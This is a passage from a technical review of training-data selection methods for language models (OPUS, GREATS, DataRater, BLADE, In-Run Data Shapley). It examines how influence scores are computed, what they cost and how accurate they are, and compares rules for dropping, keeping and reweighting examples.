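*OPUS* also has to compare preconditioned candidates with each other to compute its redundancy penalty. It compresses the gradients with CountSketch to avoid handling them in full each time. CountSketch randomly assigns each entry of a gradient to one of a small number of buckets, gives it a random sign, and adds up the signed entries in each bucket. *OPUS* uses the same buckets and signs for every gradient from a layer, so it can estimate the dot product of two gradients from their bucket sums alone.

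The estimate is correct on average because entries that land in the same bucket are as likely to add to the result as to subtract from it. For instance, example A has gradient (1, 1) and the target gradient is (2, 1). If both entries are in the same bucket, the estimate is 2 × 3 = 6 when their signs are equal and 0 × 1 = 0 when they differ. The average is 3, which is correct, but each estimate is off by 3.

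More buckets make the estimate more accurate. Wang and colleagues use 8,192, which compresses the 10.24-million-entry gradients of GPT-2 XL by a factor of about 1,250. The typical error is at most about 1% of the product of the two gradients' lengths. This may be harmless when an example's gradient clearly points towards or away from the target's. But gradients in large models are often nearly perpendicular, and then the error can change the sign of the score. *OPUS* selects examples by weighted random draws, so a wrong sign on a score near zero only slightly changes an example's chance of selection. Such errors would matter more under a rule that dropped every example with a negative score.

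The published tests do not show how large the sketch has to be. Doubling its size from 8,192 to 16,384 should make the scores more accurate, but the average benchmark result was lower with the larger sketch. This suggests that the differences in results are mostly chance variation between runs.

The amount of computation needed to make a sketch depends on the optimizer. Muon's frozen matrix mixes the entries of a gradient, so the program has to process all of them, and the computation grows with the number of inputs times the number of outputs. For AdamW, Wang and colleagues say it grows with the number of inputs plus the number of outputs. That seems too low, since AdamW stores a separate scale for every weight, and applying them all means visiting every entry.

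### Scoring part of each sequence

The other large saving in *OPUS* comes from scoring each candidate on only 512 tokens, though the program trains on the full sequences it keeps. Those sequences have 6,144 tokens for GPT-2 XL and 24,576 for GPT-2 Large, so the score covers about 8% and 2% of a candidate, respectively. The score is a poor guide to the rest of the sequence if the subject or quality changes.

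With these savings, Wang and colleagues report an overhead of 4.7% for GPT-2 XL trained with Muon, and they estimate that a direct implementation would slow training by more than 3.5 times. The 4.7% is hard to reconstruct from their settings. They score 32 candidates on 512 tokens each, or 16,384 tokens, which is a sixth of the 98,304 tokens they process when training on the 16 they keep. Even without computing weight gradients, scoring should add about a tenth to the work. They also describe the sketch inconsistently, writing in one place that they turned random projection off unless stated otherwise and in another that they used it during scoring with 8,192 buckets.

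### What scoring still costs

The overhead of 8% for SGD scores and about 5% for Adam scores applies to batches that the model would have trained on anyway. A method that drops examples has to process more candidates to keep the same number for the update. The forward pass, the backward pass through the activations and the computation of the weight gradients each take roughly a third of an ordinary step. If a method scores two full candidates for every one it keeps, it does the first two parts twice and the third once, about 67% more work per kept example. Dropping one candidate in six adds only about 13%. Both estimates assume that the program reuses the scoring pass for the update. *OPUS* cannot reuse its scoring pass, which covers only part of each sequence, so it runs a new forward and backward pass on the candidates it keeps.

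Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on whether text or computing time is scarcer. For a developer with plenty of text but limited computing time, the fair comparison is with full-batch training that uses the same total computation, not just the same number of updates.

Memory is also a constraint, because the program has to hold a layer's inputs and output errors for every candidate and target example until it has scored the candidates. *OPUS* discards them layer by layer. If the batch is too large for the GPU, Wang and colleagues suggest splitting it into smaller parts and adding up their gradients, though this may take longer. The program must then either store the target gradient or recompute it for each part.

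Splitting the batch is also harder for methods that keep a fixed share, because the selection depends on the scores of all the candidates. In the *OPUS* runs on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, the program gathers scores from all the GPUs before it selects any examples. A first-order rule that dropped exactly the examples with negative estimated influence could keep or drop each example as soon as it was scored, as long as the divisor for the update stayed fixed.

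Finally, the target gradient changes with the model, so the target examples have to go through the model at every step. The eight target sequences in *OPUS* make a scoring pass over 32 candidates 25% larger. With 16 candidates, they would make it 50% larger. Using fewer targets takes less compute but gives a noisier direction. Building the target pool can also take compute before training starts. To build one that resembles the benchmarks in *OPUS*, Wang and colleagues ran a text encoder over the pre-training documents and kept the closest matches, up to 30 million tokens.

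## Rules for dropping, keeping and reweighting examples

Suppose a candidate batch holds eight examples with influence scores of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, −1 and −2, in thousandths of a unit of loss. Turning these scores into an update still requires a rule.

### Dropping the negatives or keeping a fixed share

The sign rule drops every example with a negative score, which here means two. Keeping the top half drops four, including two with positive scores. If training on the top half of each batch beats training on the full batch, the gain could come from leaving out examples with negative scores, from concentrating the update on the best examples, or from both. GREATS and OPUS keep a fixed share, usually half, so their results do not show how well the sign rule would work.

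Which rule is predicted to work better depends on how the program scales the update. The table gives the predicted fall in target-set loss, in thousandths, for two common scaling choices.

| Examples kept | Sum of gradients divided by 8 | Sum divided by the number kept |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| Six (sign rule) | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| Four (top half) | 1.75 | 3.50 |
| One (highest score) | 0.63 | 5.00 |

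Dropping every example with negative estimated influence gives the largest predicted improvement when the update divides the sum of the kept gradients by a fixed number. If the update instead averages over the kept examples, the largest predicted improvement comes from keeping only the example with the highest estimated influence. Training on that one example would be a mistake, though, because the first-order prediction ignores curvature and the noise in the example's gradient.

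Keeping a fixed share of each batch also means that whether an example is kept depends on the rest of its batch. For example, if a text scores higher than 60% of the training data, the top-half rule keeps it in about 71% of random batches of eight and drops it in the rest, where at least four other texts score higher. The sign rule uses only the text's own score.

### Side effects on the batch and the step

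Dropping examples makes the update noisier. If the examples' gradients vary independently, averaging four of them instead of eight doubles the variance of the average.

Dropping examples can also change the length of the step. If the sum of the remaining gradients is divided by a fixed number, the total weight of the examples in the update shrinks. Adam largely cancels this effect when the shrinkage is the same at every step, because it divides by the typical size of recent gradients. But the sign rule keeps a different number of examples at each step, so a batch with only two examples left would usually contribute much less than the batches around it.

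Researchers also have to choose what to hold constant when they compare a selection method with ordinary training. In the GREATS experiments, Wang and colleagues drew the same number of candidates for every method. The selection methods updated on half of them and the full-batch baseline updated on all of them, which tests whether training on half of a batch can match training on the whole batch. In the *OPUS* pre-training runs, Wang and colleagues gave each method 30 billion tokens of updates, so OPUS had to draw more candidates than it used. This tests whether it helps to choose from a larger supply of text.

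Some batches may contain no positive examples. If half of all examples had negative scores, this would happen in one of every 256 batches of eight examples. It would happen in one of every 16 batches of four, the size GREATS used for two of its fine-tuning tasks. In five of every 16 batches of four, fewer than two examples would be positive, so a rule that keeps two would train on at least one negative example.

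If no example in a batch has positive estimated influence, the sign rule drops the whole batch, and a program that averages over the kept examples would divide by zero. The program needs a fallback, such as drawing another batch or skipping the update. With Adam, skipping the update requires not running the optimizer at all, because momentum from earlier steps still changes the model's weights when the gradient is zero.

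### Greedy selection in GREATS

Both rules can keep near-duplicates, which help less together than their separate scores suggest. GREATS deals with this by choosing examples one at a time:

1. Draw a candidate batch and compute each candidate's first-order score, η v·g.
2. Move the candidate with the highest current score into the selected set.
3. Subtract η² g·Hg* from the score of every remaining candidate, where g* is the gradient of the example just chosen and H is either the Hessian of the target-set loss or the identity matrix.
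4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the selected set holds k examples.
5. Update the model once on the selected set, then draw the next batch.

Suppose the examples scoring 5 and 4 are near-duplicates with a correction of 3.5, and no other pair interacts. GREATS picks the 5 first, which lowers the 4's score to 0.5. It then picks the 3, the 2 and one of the 1s, for a predicted total of 11. Picking the four examples with the highest original scores would give 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 − 3.5 = 10.5.

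The correction can also raise a score. If an example scores −1 and its gradient points away from the gradients of the examples already chosen, the correction subtracts a negative number, which may lift the score above zero. A program could stop as soon as the best remaining score fell below zero, which would give a sign rule that accounts for redundancy. GREATS instead continues until it has k examples, whatever their scores.

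An ordinary greedy algorithm would need 392 trial updates to choose 16 examples out of 32. GREATS needs none because it works from the gradients' dot products. Wang and colleagues cite a guarantee that greedy selection reaches at least 63% of the best possible value. It requires that adding an example never lowers the total and that each example adds less as the set grows. Examples with negative influence break the first condition, and examples with opposing gradients can break the second, so the guarantee does not strictly cover this problem.

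The correction may also have little effect when the identity matrix replaces the Hessian. Dividing the score and the correction by η leaves g·v for the score and η g·g* for the correction. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with a learning rate of 0.00002, so if the two dot products were equal, the correction would be one fifty-thousandth of the score. Near-duplicates with long gradients have a larger g·g*, but even if it were a thousand times larger than g·v, the correction would lower the score by only 2%. At such learning rates, GREATS with the identity matrix probably picks nearly the same examples as a plain top-half rule. The actual Hessian can have much more curvature than the identity matrix, and including it improved predictions of the loss change in a test on GPT-2.

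### Random draws in OPUS

OPUS draws examples at random, favoring those with higher scores, to rely less on a noisy target gradient. It uses Boltzmann sampling, so the probability of drawing an example is proportional to exp(U/τ), where U is the example's score after the redundancy penalty and τ is a setting called the temperature. After each draw, OPUS updates the redundancy penalties and draws again from the remaining candidates until it has filled its quota.

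For the batch of eight, with no redundancy, the chances on the first draw are:

| Score | Temperature 1 | Temperature 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62.8% | 22.3% |
| 4 | 23.1% | 18.3% |
| 3 | 8.5% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 12.2% |
| 1 (each of the two) | 1.1% | 10.0% |
| −1 | 0.2% | 6.7% |
| −2 | 0.1% | 5.5% |

At a temperature close to zero, the program nearly always takes the best remaining example, as GREATS does. At a very high temperature, it chooses almost uniformly at random. A score of zero has no special role at any temperature. Subtracting 6 from all eight scores would make them all negative but leave the probabilities unchanged.

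The effect of the temperature depends on the size of the scores. In *OPUS*, Wang and colleagues use a temperature of 0.9, but their scores are predicted falls in loss, which are usually far smaller than 0.9 for a single step. If the eight scores in the table are in thousandths, a temperature of 0.9 is 900 on the table's scale. The best example then has a 12.55% chance of being drawn first, and the worst has a 12.45% chance. The published algorithm doesn't rescale the scores, so either the actual program does or its selection was close to random.

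The tests of the sampling rule don't settle this. On GPT-2 Large, temperatures of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 gave average benchmark scores of 39.88, 40.25 and 39.87, compared with 39.72 for random selection. These differences are small and could be due to chance. On GPT-2 XL, sampling averaged 41.75 and greedy selection 40.49, but over nine-tenths of that gap comes from one of the ten benchmarks, a test of what pronouns refer to. On the other nine, sampling was ahead by an average of 0.12 points.

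### Weights instead of choices

A program can also use the percentages in the table as weights, so that all eight examples contribute to the update. At temperature 5, the best example counts about four times as much as the worst. Weights that add up to one keep the gradient at roughly its usual size, but uneven weights make the update noisier. One divided by the sum of the squared weights gives the number of equally weighted examples that would produce the same noise. That number is 6.8 at temperature 5 and 2.2 at temperature 1.

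These weights never reach zero, so the examples scored −1 and −2 still pull the model slightly in the wrong direction. But a small error in a score changes the weight only slightly, whereas under the sign rule it can determine whether an example is kept. Other schemes weight an example by how well its gradient aligns with the gradients of the rest of the batch.

Thakkar, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to reweight pre-training data in *Self-Influence Guided Data Reweighting for Language Model Pre-training*. They used no target set and scored text by its self-influence, the dot product of its gradient with itself. This is the squared length of the gradient, so it is never negative and its sign can't be used to choose examples. They found that text with scrambled word order had much higher self-influence than normal text in English, Hindi and Bengali.

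The PRESENCE method turns self-influence scores into weights in two stages. For the first 100,000 of a million steps, it gives more weight to text with high self-influence, because large gradients drive early learning. After that, it gives such text less weight, because a large gradient in a well-trained model often indicates noise. To save time, it computes the scores from only two layers and gives one weight to each group of 128 examples, but training still took 30% longer. Doubling the strength of the weighting in either direction made the results worse.

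Thakkar and colleagues trained two sizes of mT5, a multilingual language model, and PRESENCE improved both on all five benchmarks. The larger model gained up to 20 points, but this probably overstates the benefit. Without reweighting, the larger model did worse than the smaller one on most benchmarks, which suggests that something went wrong with its baseline run.

### Dropping for one step or for good

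An online rule drops an example from one update. If training goes through the data several times, the example comes back and gets a score from a newer model. Deleting it from the dataset removes it from every later update. Dropping it for one update is easier to reverse, because a wrong estimate affects only that update and rescoring corrects it without anyone having to notice. To undo a deletion, a developer has to find the mistake, restore the text and train on it, possibly in a new run.

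Rescoring an example at each visit helps most when the scoring errors are independent. Suppose a useful example has a 20% chance of wrongly getting a negative score at each visit. A program that deletes examples for good after one negative score would lose it on the first visit 20% of the time. A program that drops examples for one step at a time would miss it on all of its first four visits only 0.16% of the time. Rescoring doesn't protect against a badly chosen target set, which would cause the same error at every visit.

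In pre-training that goes through the data once, dropping a text temporarily is mostly the same as dropping it permanently, because the text does not return during that run unless the program saves it for later. The dataset stays intact, though, so the next run can still use the text.

Thakkar and colleagues used self-influence both to filter texts permanently and to reweight them. For permanent filtering, they trained a scoring model, removed the texts with the highest self-influence and trained a new model on the rest. They reported results for both methods on three benchmarks after 200,000 steps. Permanent filtering did better on all three when they fine-tuned the models only on English, but reweighting did better on two when they added translated training data. Neither method was clearly better, but permanent filtering required an extra training run for the scoring model.

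### Learning the weights

The influence score estimates an example's effect over only one training step. Bilevel optimization can account for later effects by searching for the example weights directly. Its inner problem is to train a model on the weighted data, and its outer problem is to find the weights that give the trained model the lowest target-set loss. An example that hurts now but helps later can therefore get a high weight. Solving this exactly would mean retraining the model for every set of weights, so practical methods use approximations.

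The weights can apply to whole groups of examples. *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) describes a simple test with just two weights, one for responses that people preferred and one for responses they rejected. The method learns both weights while fine-tuning a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and if it works, it should give the preferred group more weight.

*DataRater* (Calian, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate 50-million-parameter model to rate individual texts. A softmax, the same exponential formula that OPUS uses for its probabilities, converts the ratings in each batch into weights that add up to one. A language model takes two updates on the weighted batches, and the program then measures its loss on held-out text. Backpropagating through both updates gives the derivative of that loss with respect to each rating. The program uses this derivative,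 called a metagradient, to train the rating model.

The metagradient is closely related to the influence score. With only one update, the effect of an example's weight is its first-order score, except that the target gradient comes from the updated model. A second update adds the first update's effect on later gradients. Because the weights must add up to one, a rating rises only if the example's influence is above the weighted average for its batch. With equal weights, the average of the eight scores is 1.625, so the metagradient would raise the ratings of the examples that score 5, 4, 3 and 2 and lower the other four, including both that score 1. The top-half rule splits the batch the same way.

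Calian and colleagues tried looking one, two, four and eight updates ahead, and two worked about as well as more. The bigger difference from an online score is that the rating model learns from eight language models as they train and restart, and each text gets one fixed rating that reflects its value across many stages of training. They contrast this with concurrent metagradient work by Engstrom and colleagues, which learns a separate weight for every example and so cannot rate new text.

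DataRater learns continuous weights, but in its main experiments Calian and colleagues removed a fixed share of the lowest-rated texts and trained new models on the rest with equal weights. The best share to remove was 10% for C4 (a heavily filtered collection of web text), 50% for a less filtered version of C4, and 75% for the Pile. A share that works on one dataset may therefore be a poor choice for another.

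Filtering improved 73 of 84 comparisons across datasets, model sizes and measures. In the best case, a model with 1 billion parameters matched its baseline with 46.6% less compute, including the compute used for filtering. On C4 the gains were small, and some benchmark results got worse. Training the rating model took a further 58.4% of the compute needed to train one 1-billion-parameter model. Even in the best case, a single run would use about 12% more compute in total than ordinary training, so the method saves compute only if the developer uses the ratings for at least two runs.

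*BLADE* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) selects individual tokens during training without backpropagating through updates. It keeps a second copy of the model, called the reference model. Every 1,000 steps, it resets the reference model to match the main model, then trains the reference model briefly on both the target set and the selected training tokens. A token's score is the main model's loss on it minus the reference model's loss. *BLADE* computes the training loss only on the 60% of tokens with the highest scores, but keeps the other tokens in the text as context.

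This score also derives from the influence score. If the reference model took one small step down the target gradient, its loss on a token would fall by about the step length times v·g, the token's first-order influence. Training the reference for several steps extends this calculation. Wang and colleagues prove that the weights approach a stationary point of the full bilevel problem if BLADE rescores every token in the dataset at each step. In the experiments, BLADE scores one batch at a time, so the proof does not cover the method as tested.

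Three Llama-type models were further pre-trained on 5 billion tokens of mathematical web text, with worked maths problems as the target set. The table shows average accuracy on nine benchmarks. RHO-1 is a similar method whose reference model stays fixed.

| Model size | All 5 billion tokens | Random 60% | RHO-1, 60% | BLADE, 60% | Extra training time for BLADE over all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
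| 1.1 billion | 16.7 | 14.7 | 25.7 | 29.7 | 57% |
| 7 billion | 33.8 | 32.3 | 41.1 | 43.8 | 42% |
| 13 billion | 43.7 | 42.8 | 52.5 | 54.4 | 61% |

The gains over full-batch training are large, but selection may not explain all of them. BLADE and RHO-1 used the worked problems to train their reference models, while the full-batch baseline did not use them. Adding the problems to the baseline's training data would show how much selection contributed. The full-batch runs also stopped much earlier, and training them for the remaining time could have narrowed the gap.

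With general instruction data as the target set, the advantage was much smaller. BLADE averaged 51.9% on eight benchmarks, compared with 50.7% for RHO-1 and 49.7% for training on everything. In the maths experiment, keeping 80% of the tokens worked less well than keeping 60%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to noisy or redundant tokens. They did not test a rule that keeps exactly the tokens with positive scores. They also describe *BLISS* (2025), which keeps the second-derivative calculations that BLADE avoids but makes them practical by using very small models.

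## Measurements of how accurate the scores are

Researchers can check an influence score by measuring the loss change it predicts. Scores that account for the optimizer predict the loss change from a single step very well. Their accuracy for a finished model is much less certain, partly because even two runs on the same data end with different losses.

Most of these checks report a correlation. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, with 1 for a perfect rising line and 0 for no linear relationship. Spearman correlation does the same for their ranks. Neither changes if every score rises by the same amount, so scores that were all 0.01 too high could correlate perfectly with the true values and still have many wrong signs. A high correlation is therefore more direct evidence for keeping the top-scoring share of each batch than for dropping exactly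 the examples with negative scores.

### The loss change in one step

In the In-Run Data Shapley paper, Wang and colleagues tested their scores on GPT-2 at step 3,500 of training on the Pile, using a batch of 16 examples. Computing exact Shapley values would require measuring the target-set loss after an update on each of the batch's 65,536 subsets, so they estimated the values from 1,000 random orders of the examples. The first-order scores typically differed from these estimates by about 0.0003 (root mean squared error).

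Both that error and the scores are tiny. The learning rate was 0.0003, so a dot product of 1 between an example's gradient and the target gradient gives a score of only 0.0003. The error could easily change the sign of a score close to zero.

Doubling the learning rate to 0.0006 raised the error fourfold to 0.0012, the increase the theory predicts. The scores still put the examples in nearly the right order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.99. At a learning rate of 0.005, well above the usual rates for pre-training, the correlation fell to 0.79.

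A separate test compared the predicted and actual loss changes for updates on groups of examples. The first-order predictions had a Spearman correlation above 0.94 with the actual changes, and adding the second-order term did not notably improve it. This supports using the first-order score, which takes less compute, at least for small steps.

Both tests checked predictions of the effect of a plain SGD step, although Wang and colleagues trained the model with AdamW, which takes much longer steps. With a gradient of length 1 and a learning rate of 0.0003, an SGD step moves the model's parameters a total distance of 0.0003. An AdamW step can move each of GPT-2's 124 million parameters by about that much, for a total distance of up to 3.3. First-order predictions get worse as steps get longer, so these tests were easier than predicting the effect of the steps used in training.

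### The optimizer actually used

Ding and colleagues made one-step Adam updates, measured the change in target-set loss, and compared it with the predictions of two scores. The Adam-aware score, which applies Adam's rescaling to each gradient, had a Pearson correlation of 0.999 with the measured changes. The SGD score had a correlation of 0.84. When they varied the learning rate from 0.0000001 to 0.001, the Adam-aware score's correlation stayed above 0.96, while the SGD score's correlation was lower and less stable.

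The same paper contains several other correlations for SGD, some of them much lower:

| Comparison | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|
| Adam-aware scores and measured effects of Adam steps, same run | 0.999 |
| SGD scores and measured effects of Adam steps, same run | 0.84 |
| SGD scores, as given in the list of contributions | 0.74 |
| SGD scores, as given in the abstract | 0.11 |
| Retraining-based Shapley values under SGD and under Adam | 0.06 |

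The 0.74 appears beside the result for the Adam-aware score, so it seems to describe the same comparison as the 0.84. The 0.74 may come from another learning rate or an earlier version of the experiment. The abstract gives 0.11 as the correlation between SGD scores and true contributions under Adam, but the paper never links it to a particular experiment. It probably comes from a plot that compares scores from two runs, one with SGD and one with Adam.

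For online selection, 0.84 is the most relevant figure for SGD scores. A program that scores examples as if it were training with SGD uses the wrong formula, but it still applies that formula to the current parameters of the model it is training with Adam. The two lowest correlations come from comparing models that followed different paths through training, so they mainly show that an example's value depends on how the model was trained.

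Even with a correlation of 0.84, many scores can have the wrong sign. If the scores and the true effects both followed bell curves centred on zero, about 18% of the scores would have the wrong sign, compared with about 1% at a correlation of 0.999. But Wang and colleagues found that most In-Run Data Shapley values were close to zero and a few were far larger. A few large values can produce a high Pearson correlation even if many small ones have the wrong sign.

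The 0.999 may also overstate how well the score distinguishes between examples. Ding and colleagues' formula includes the movement caused by Adam's old momentum, which is the same for every example at a given step. If they pooled examples from several steps, some of the agreement would come from this shared movement.

The 0.06 has a different weakness, which is that Ding and colleagues estimated those Shapley values by retraining models on random subsets of the data, a method that gives noisy estimates. If two sets of estimates made with the same optimizer had a correlation of only 0.2, the correlation between sets made with different optimizers would probably be no higher. Without the same-optimizer correlation, readers cannot tell how much of the disagreement comes from the optimizer.

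There is evidence that this noise can be severe. Wang and colleagues took 1,000 images, gave a tenth of them wrong labels, and tested how well different methods found the mistakes. Retraining-based Shapley values, estimated from 1,000 training runs, ranked a wrongly labelled image below a correctly labelled one 58% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In-Run Data Shapley did so 68% of the time, using a single run. A practical number of retraining runs can therefore give a less accurate result than the estimate being tested, even though retraining is often treated as the ground truth.

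Tests with a known answer have also given conflicting results for SGD scores. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite training texts, used the rewritten versions as targets, and checked where the originals ranked among 320,000 texts. The original ranked first when the target was a partial copy or a close paraphrase. Ding and colleagues ran a similar test on DistilGPT-2, a smaller model, with about 1,000 texts. When the target was a lightly edited copy, the original's average rank was 166 with SGD scores and 3.4 with Adam-aware scores.

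Wang and colleagues also trained with AdamW, so the optimizer alone is unlikely to explain why SGD scores failed on near-copies in one test and succeeded in the other. Some other difference in the set-up or the code probably matters. Tests of finding the most helpful text measure accuracy at the top of the ranking, but a rule that drops harmful examples depends on accuracy at the bottom.

### Retraining and the finished model

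Testing whether scores predict the loss of a finished model requires training other models for comparison. The standard measure is the linear datamodeling score. To calculate it, researchers:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset, usually several times with different random seeds, and average its output on a chosen test text.
3. Add up the influence scores of the examples in each subset.
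4. Calculate the Spearman correlation between these sums and the measured outputs, then average it over many test texts.

A linear datamodeling score of 1 means that the sums of the influence scores rank the subsets perfectly. But the subsets are all the same size, so adding a fixed amount to every example's influence score raises all the sums equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. Even a perfect linear datamodeling score therefore would not show that zero is the right cutoff between helpful and harmful examples.

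Adding up individual scores also ignores how examples interact. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that the examples in a training set can interact in different ways and still each have the same individual score. Testing only the sums cannot distinguish these cases.

Random seeds also limit the measured correlation. They determine the model's starting parameters and the order of the data, so repeated runs on one subset give different outputs. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) calculate the effect of this noise in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*. The measured correlation is the true one divided by √(1 + λ/R), where λ is the variance between seeds divided by the variance between subsets, and R is the number of runs per subset. The table applies this formula to their estimates of λ and gives the correlation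 that perfect scores would receive.

| Model and data | λ | One run per subset | Five runs per subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, matching questions to answers | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-9, small images | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |

These figures are Pearson correlations, which differed from the Spearman correlations by at most about 0.02 in the tests. A low published score may reflect noise from retraining as well as poor estimates. Vary and colleagues correct for this noise by estimating λ from as few as two runs per subset. Their correction reproduced the usual five-run result with two to five times fewer training runs.

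The noise is fairly small for the two language models because subsets that differ in many examples produce clearly different models. Removing a single example has a far smaller effect, which is difficult to distinguish from noise. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) repeatedly trained a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens, and the final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0082. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the starting parameters changed and 0.0072 when only the data order changed.

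With that much variation, detecting an effect of 0.001 at two standard errors would take about 540 runs with the data and 540 without it. The number of runs grows with the inverse square of the effect, so an effect of 0.00001 would take more than 5 million of each. Using the same seed for runs with and without the data might help, but small disturbances early in training can grow until they cause almost as much variation as changing the seed does.

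Larger runs may not solve the problem when the outcome is benchmark accuracy. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences between seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Much of the variation remained when the data order was fixed and only the starting parameters changed. HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, was one of the more stable measures.

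### Benchmarks for language models

Because the linear datamodeling score can take hundreds of training runs, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) built *DATE-LM*, a benchmark that tests whether scores are useful for particular tasks. In its pre-training task, each method chooses 100,000 examples of web text. A partly trained model then trains on them for 200 steps while its learning rate falls, and is evaluated on seven multiple-choice and reading tests. The benchmark runs this task from both an early and a late checkpoint, since the most useful data may change during training.

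Other tasks use the scores directly. In one, the methods have to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations. Another version adds conversations in which an assistant refuses a toxic request, and the methods performed substantially worse on it. These refusals resemble the unsafe examples in style but teach the opposite behavior. A filter that confuses the two could discard examples that make a model safer.

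No method did best on every task. Simple alternatives, such as classifiers built from language models, sometimes matched or beat the influence estimates, so a sophisticated estimate needs comparison with a simple one. The ranking of methods also depended on details of the evaluation. Jiao and colleagues selected a fixed number of examples before training, so their results do not directly measure online selection or a rule that drops negative scores.

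*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that classic influence functions performed poorly in most settings. Two of the three reasons it gives do not affect a first-order score for one training step: errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, and fine-tuning that may stop before reaching a minimum.

The third reason does apply to online selection. Changes in a model's parameters do not always correspond to changes in its behavior, so a formula can predict the parameter changes without predicting the behavior. A one-step score predicts loss instead of parameters, and loss is somewhat closer to behavior, but a small fall in loss may not change any of the model's answers.

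### Whether the sign is stable

A rule that drops examples with negative scores relies on those scores staying negative beyond one particular training set. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Helpful or Harmful Data?*, using BERT and four language tasks. They placed each of 50 examples in five training sets drawn from the same task and calculated its score in each one. They counted an example as unstable if its five scores differed in sign.

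The FreeShap paper compared Shapley values with leave-one-out scores, which give the change in test accuracy after removing an example and retraining. FreeShap reduces the computation needed for Shapley values by replacing fine-tuning with a regression based on the original model's gradients. The table shows the percentage of unstable examples.

| Task | Leave-one-out, 500 examples | Shapley, 500 examples | Leave-one-out, 2,000 examples | Shapley, 2,000 examples |
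|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 86% | 30% | 90% | 46% |
| MR (film reviews) | 98% | 18% | 100% | 44% |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 96% | 28% | 90% | 48% |
| RTE (logical entailment) | 86% | 56% | 78% | 66% |

Choosing signs at random would make about 94% of the examples unstable, so the sign of a leave-one-out score was often close to random. Shapley values left fewer examples unstable in eleven of the twelve comparisons, which also included sets of 1,000 examples. The exception was SST-2 with 1,000 examples, where 38% were unstable under leave-one-out and 50% under Shapley. The test counts a score of exactly zero as positive. Removing one example often leaves test accuracy unchanged, so this rule may make leave-one-out look more stable than it is.

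One SST-2 review, labeled positive, says that a film is "not going to be everyone's bag of popcorn" but offers something to chew on. Leave-one-out rated the review helpful in three of the five training sets and harmful in the other two, so someone using this method would have kept or removed it depending on which other reviews were in the dataset. The review's Shapley value was negative in all five sets.

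Wang and colleagues explain the difference with a bound: the chance that a score has the wrong sign is at most its variance divided by the square of its average. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the bound is 25% if the average effect is 1, but 100%, and so uninformative, if the average effect is 0.5. One example usually matters less in a larger training set, so its leave-one-out score tends to be close to zero. The Shapley value includes small subsets, where the same example has more effect.

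The Shapley value is therefore stable partly because it measures something different from leave-one-out. A developer deciding whether to remove one of 2,000 examples needs to know its effect in a set of about that size, which leave-one-out measures directly. If the sign of that effect changes from dataset to dataset, the right decision may change too. The FreeShap values are also approximations, and their Pearson correlations with Shapley values from actual fine-tuning are 0.57 to 0.84.

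A first-order score for one step avoids some of this instability because it does not depend on the other examples in the batch. It is still affected by all the data the model has already seen, since that data shaped the model's parameters. The BERT results concern accuracy after fine-tuning, so they do not show how often differences in that earlier data would change the sign of a one-step score.

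### When high scores are no better than random

Selecting examples by their individual values may produce a poor training set even when those values are accurate. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examines offline selection, in which a developer trains only on the examples with the highest Shapley values. On datasets without added errors, this sometimes did no better than choosing at random, and occasionally did worse.

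Their first reason is that one number cannot describe what an example is good for. Suppose a target set contains equal numbers of questions about mathematics and law, and three training examples have the same value. Two of them teach the same piece of mathematics and the third teaches law. The best pair includes the law example, but choosing by value does not favor it. Adding up values also assumes that each example contributes the same amount whatever else is in the training set, so the examples with the highest values may all be near-duplicates.

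A set of 20 examples has more than a million possible subsets, each of which could produce a different accuracy. Shapley values summarize these accuracies in 20 numbers, one per example, so very different patterns of accuracy can have the same values. For some of those patterns, the examples with the highest values will not form the best subset.

The scores work better when some of the data is bad. A wrongly labelled example tends to hurt training regardless of which other examples are in the set, so a low value describes it fairly well. As Tian and colleagues added more wrong labels, selection by Shapley value improved relative to random selection. It also did well on some of the language-model tasks where they left the data unaltered, which they attribute to that data already varying in quality.

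In the image experiment with In-Run Data Shapley, Wang and colleagues ranked the 1,000 images by their total first-order scores and retrained on only the top-ranked ones. Keeping the top 80% gave an accuracy of 58.0%, compared with 55.9% for a random 80%. Keeping the top 20% gave 34.4%, slightly below the 35.0% for a random 20%. The scores were more useful for removing the worst examples than for finding a small set of the best ones.

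This is mildly encouraging for a rule that drops only negative examples, because the scores seem to be better at identifying those. But neither experiment tested that rule during training.

Tian and colleagues improve selection by calculating each training example's value separately for each validation example. A training example then gets more credit for helping with questions that the selected set does not yet cover. Their method, NASH, beat ordinary Shapley selection in their experiments, which included fine-tuning BERT and Llama-2-7B. Online selection partly makes this correction too, because the target gradient changes as the model learns. Once the model has learned the mathematics, the mathematics questions usually contribute less to the gradient.

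### From one step to a whole run

Even an accurate one-step score doesn't account for how later training changes an example's effect. Wang and colleagues estimate the effect that remains at the end of training with a method called Data Value Embedding. It approximates the curvature of the loss on each later batch from the gradients of the batch's examples, so how a later example changes an earlier one's effect depends on the dot product of their gradients.

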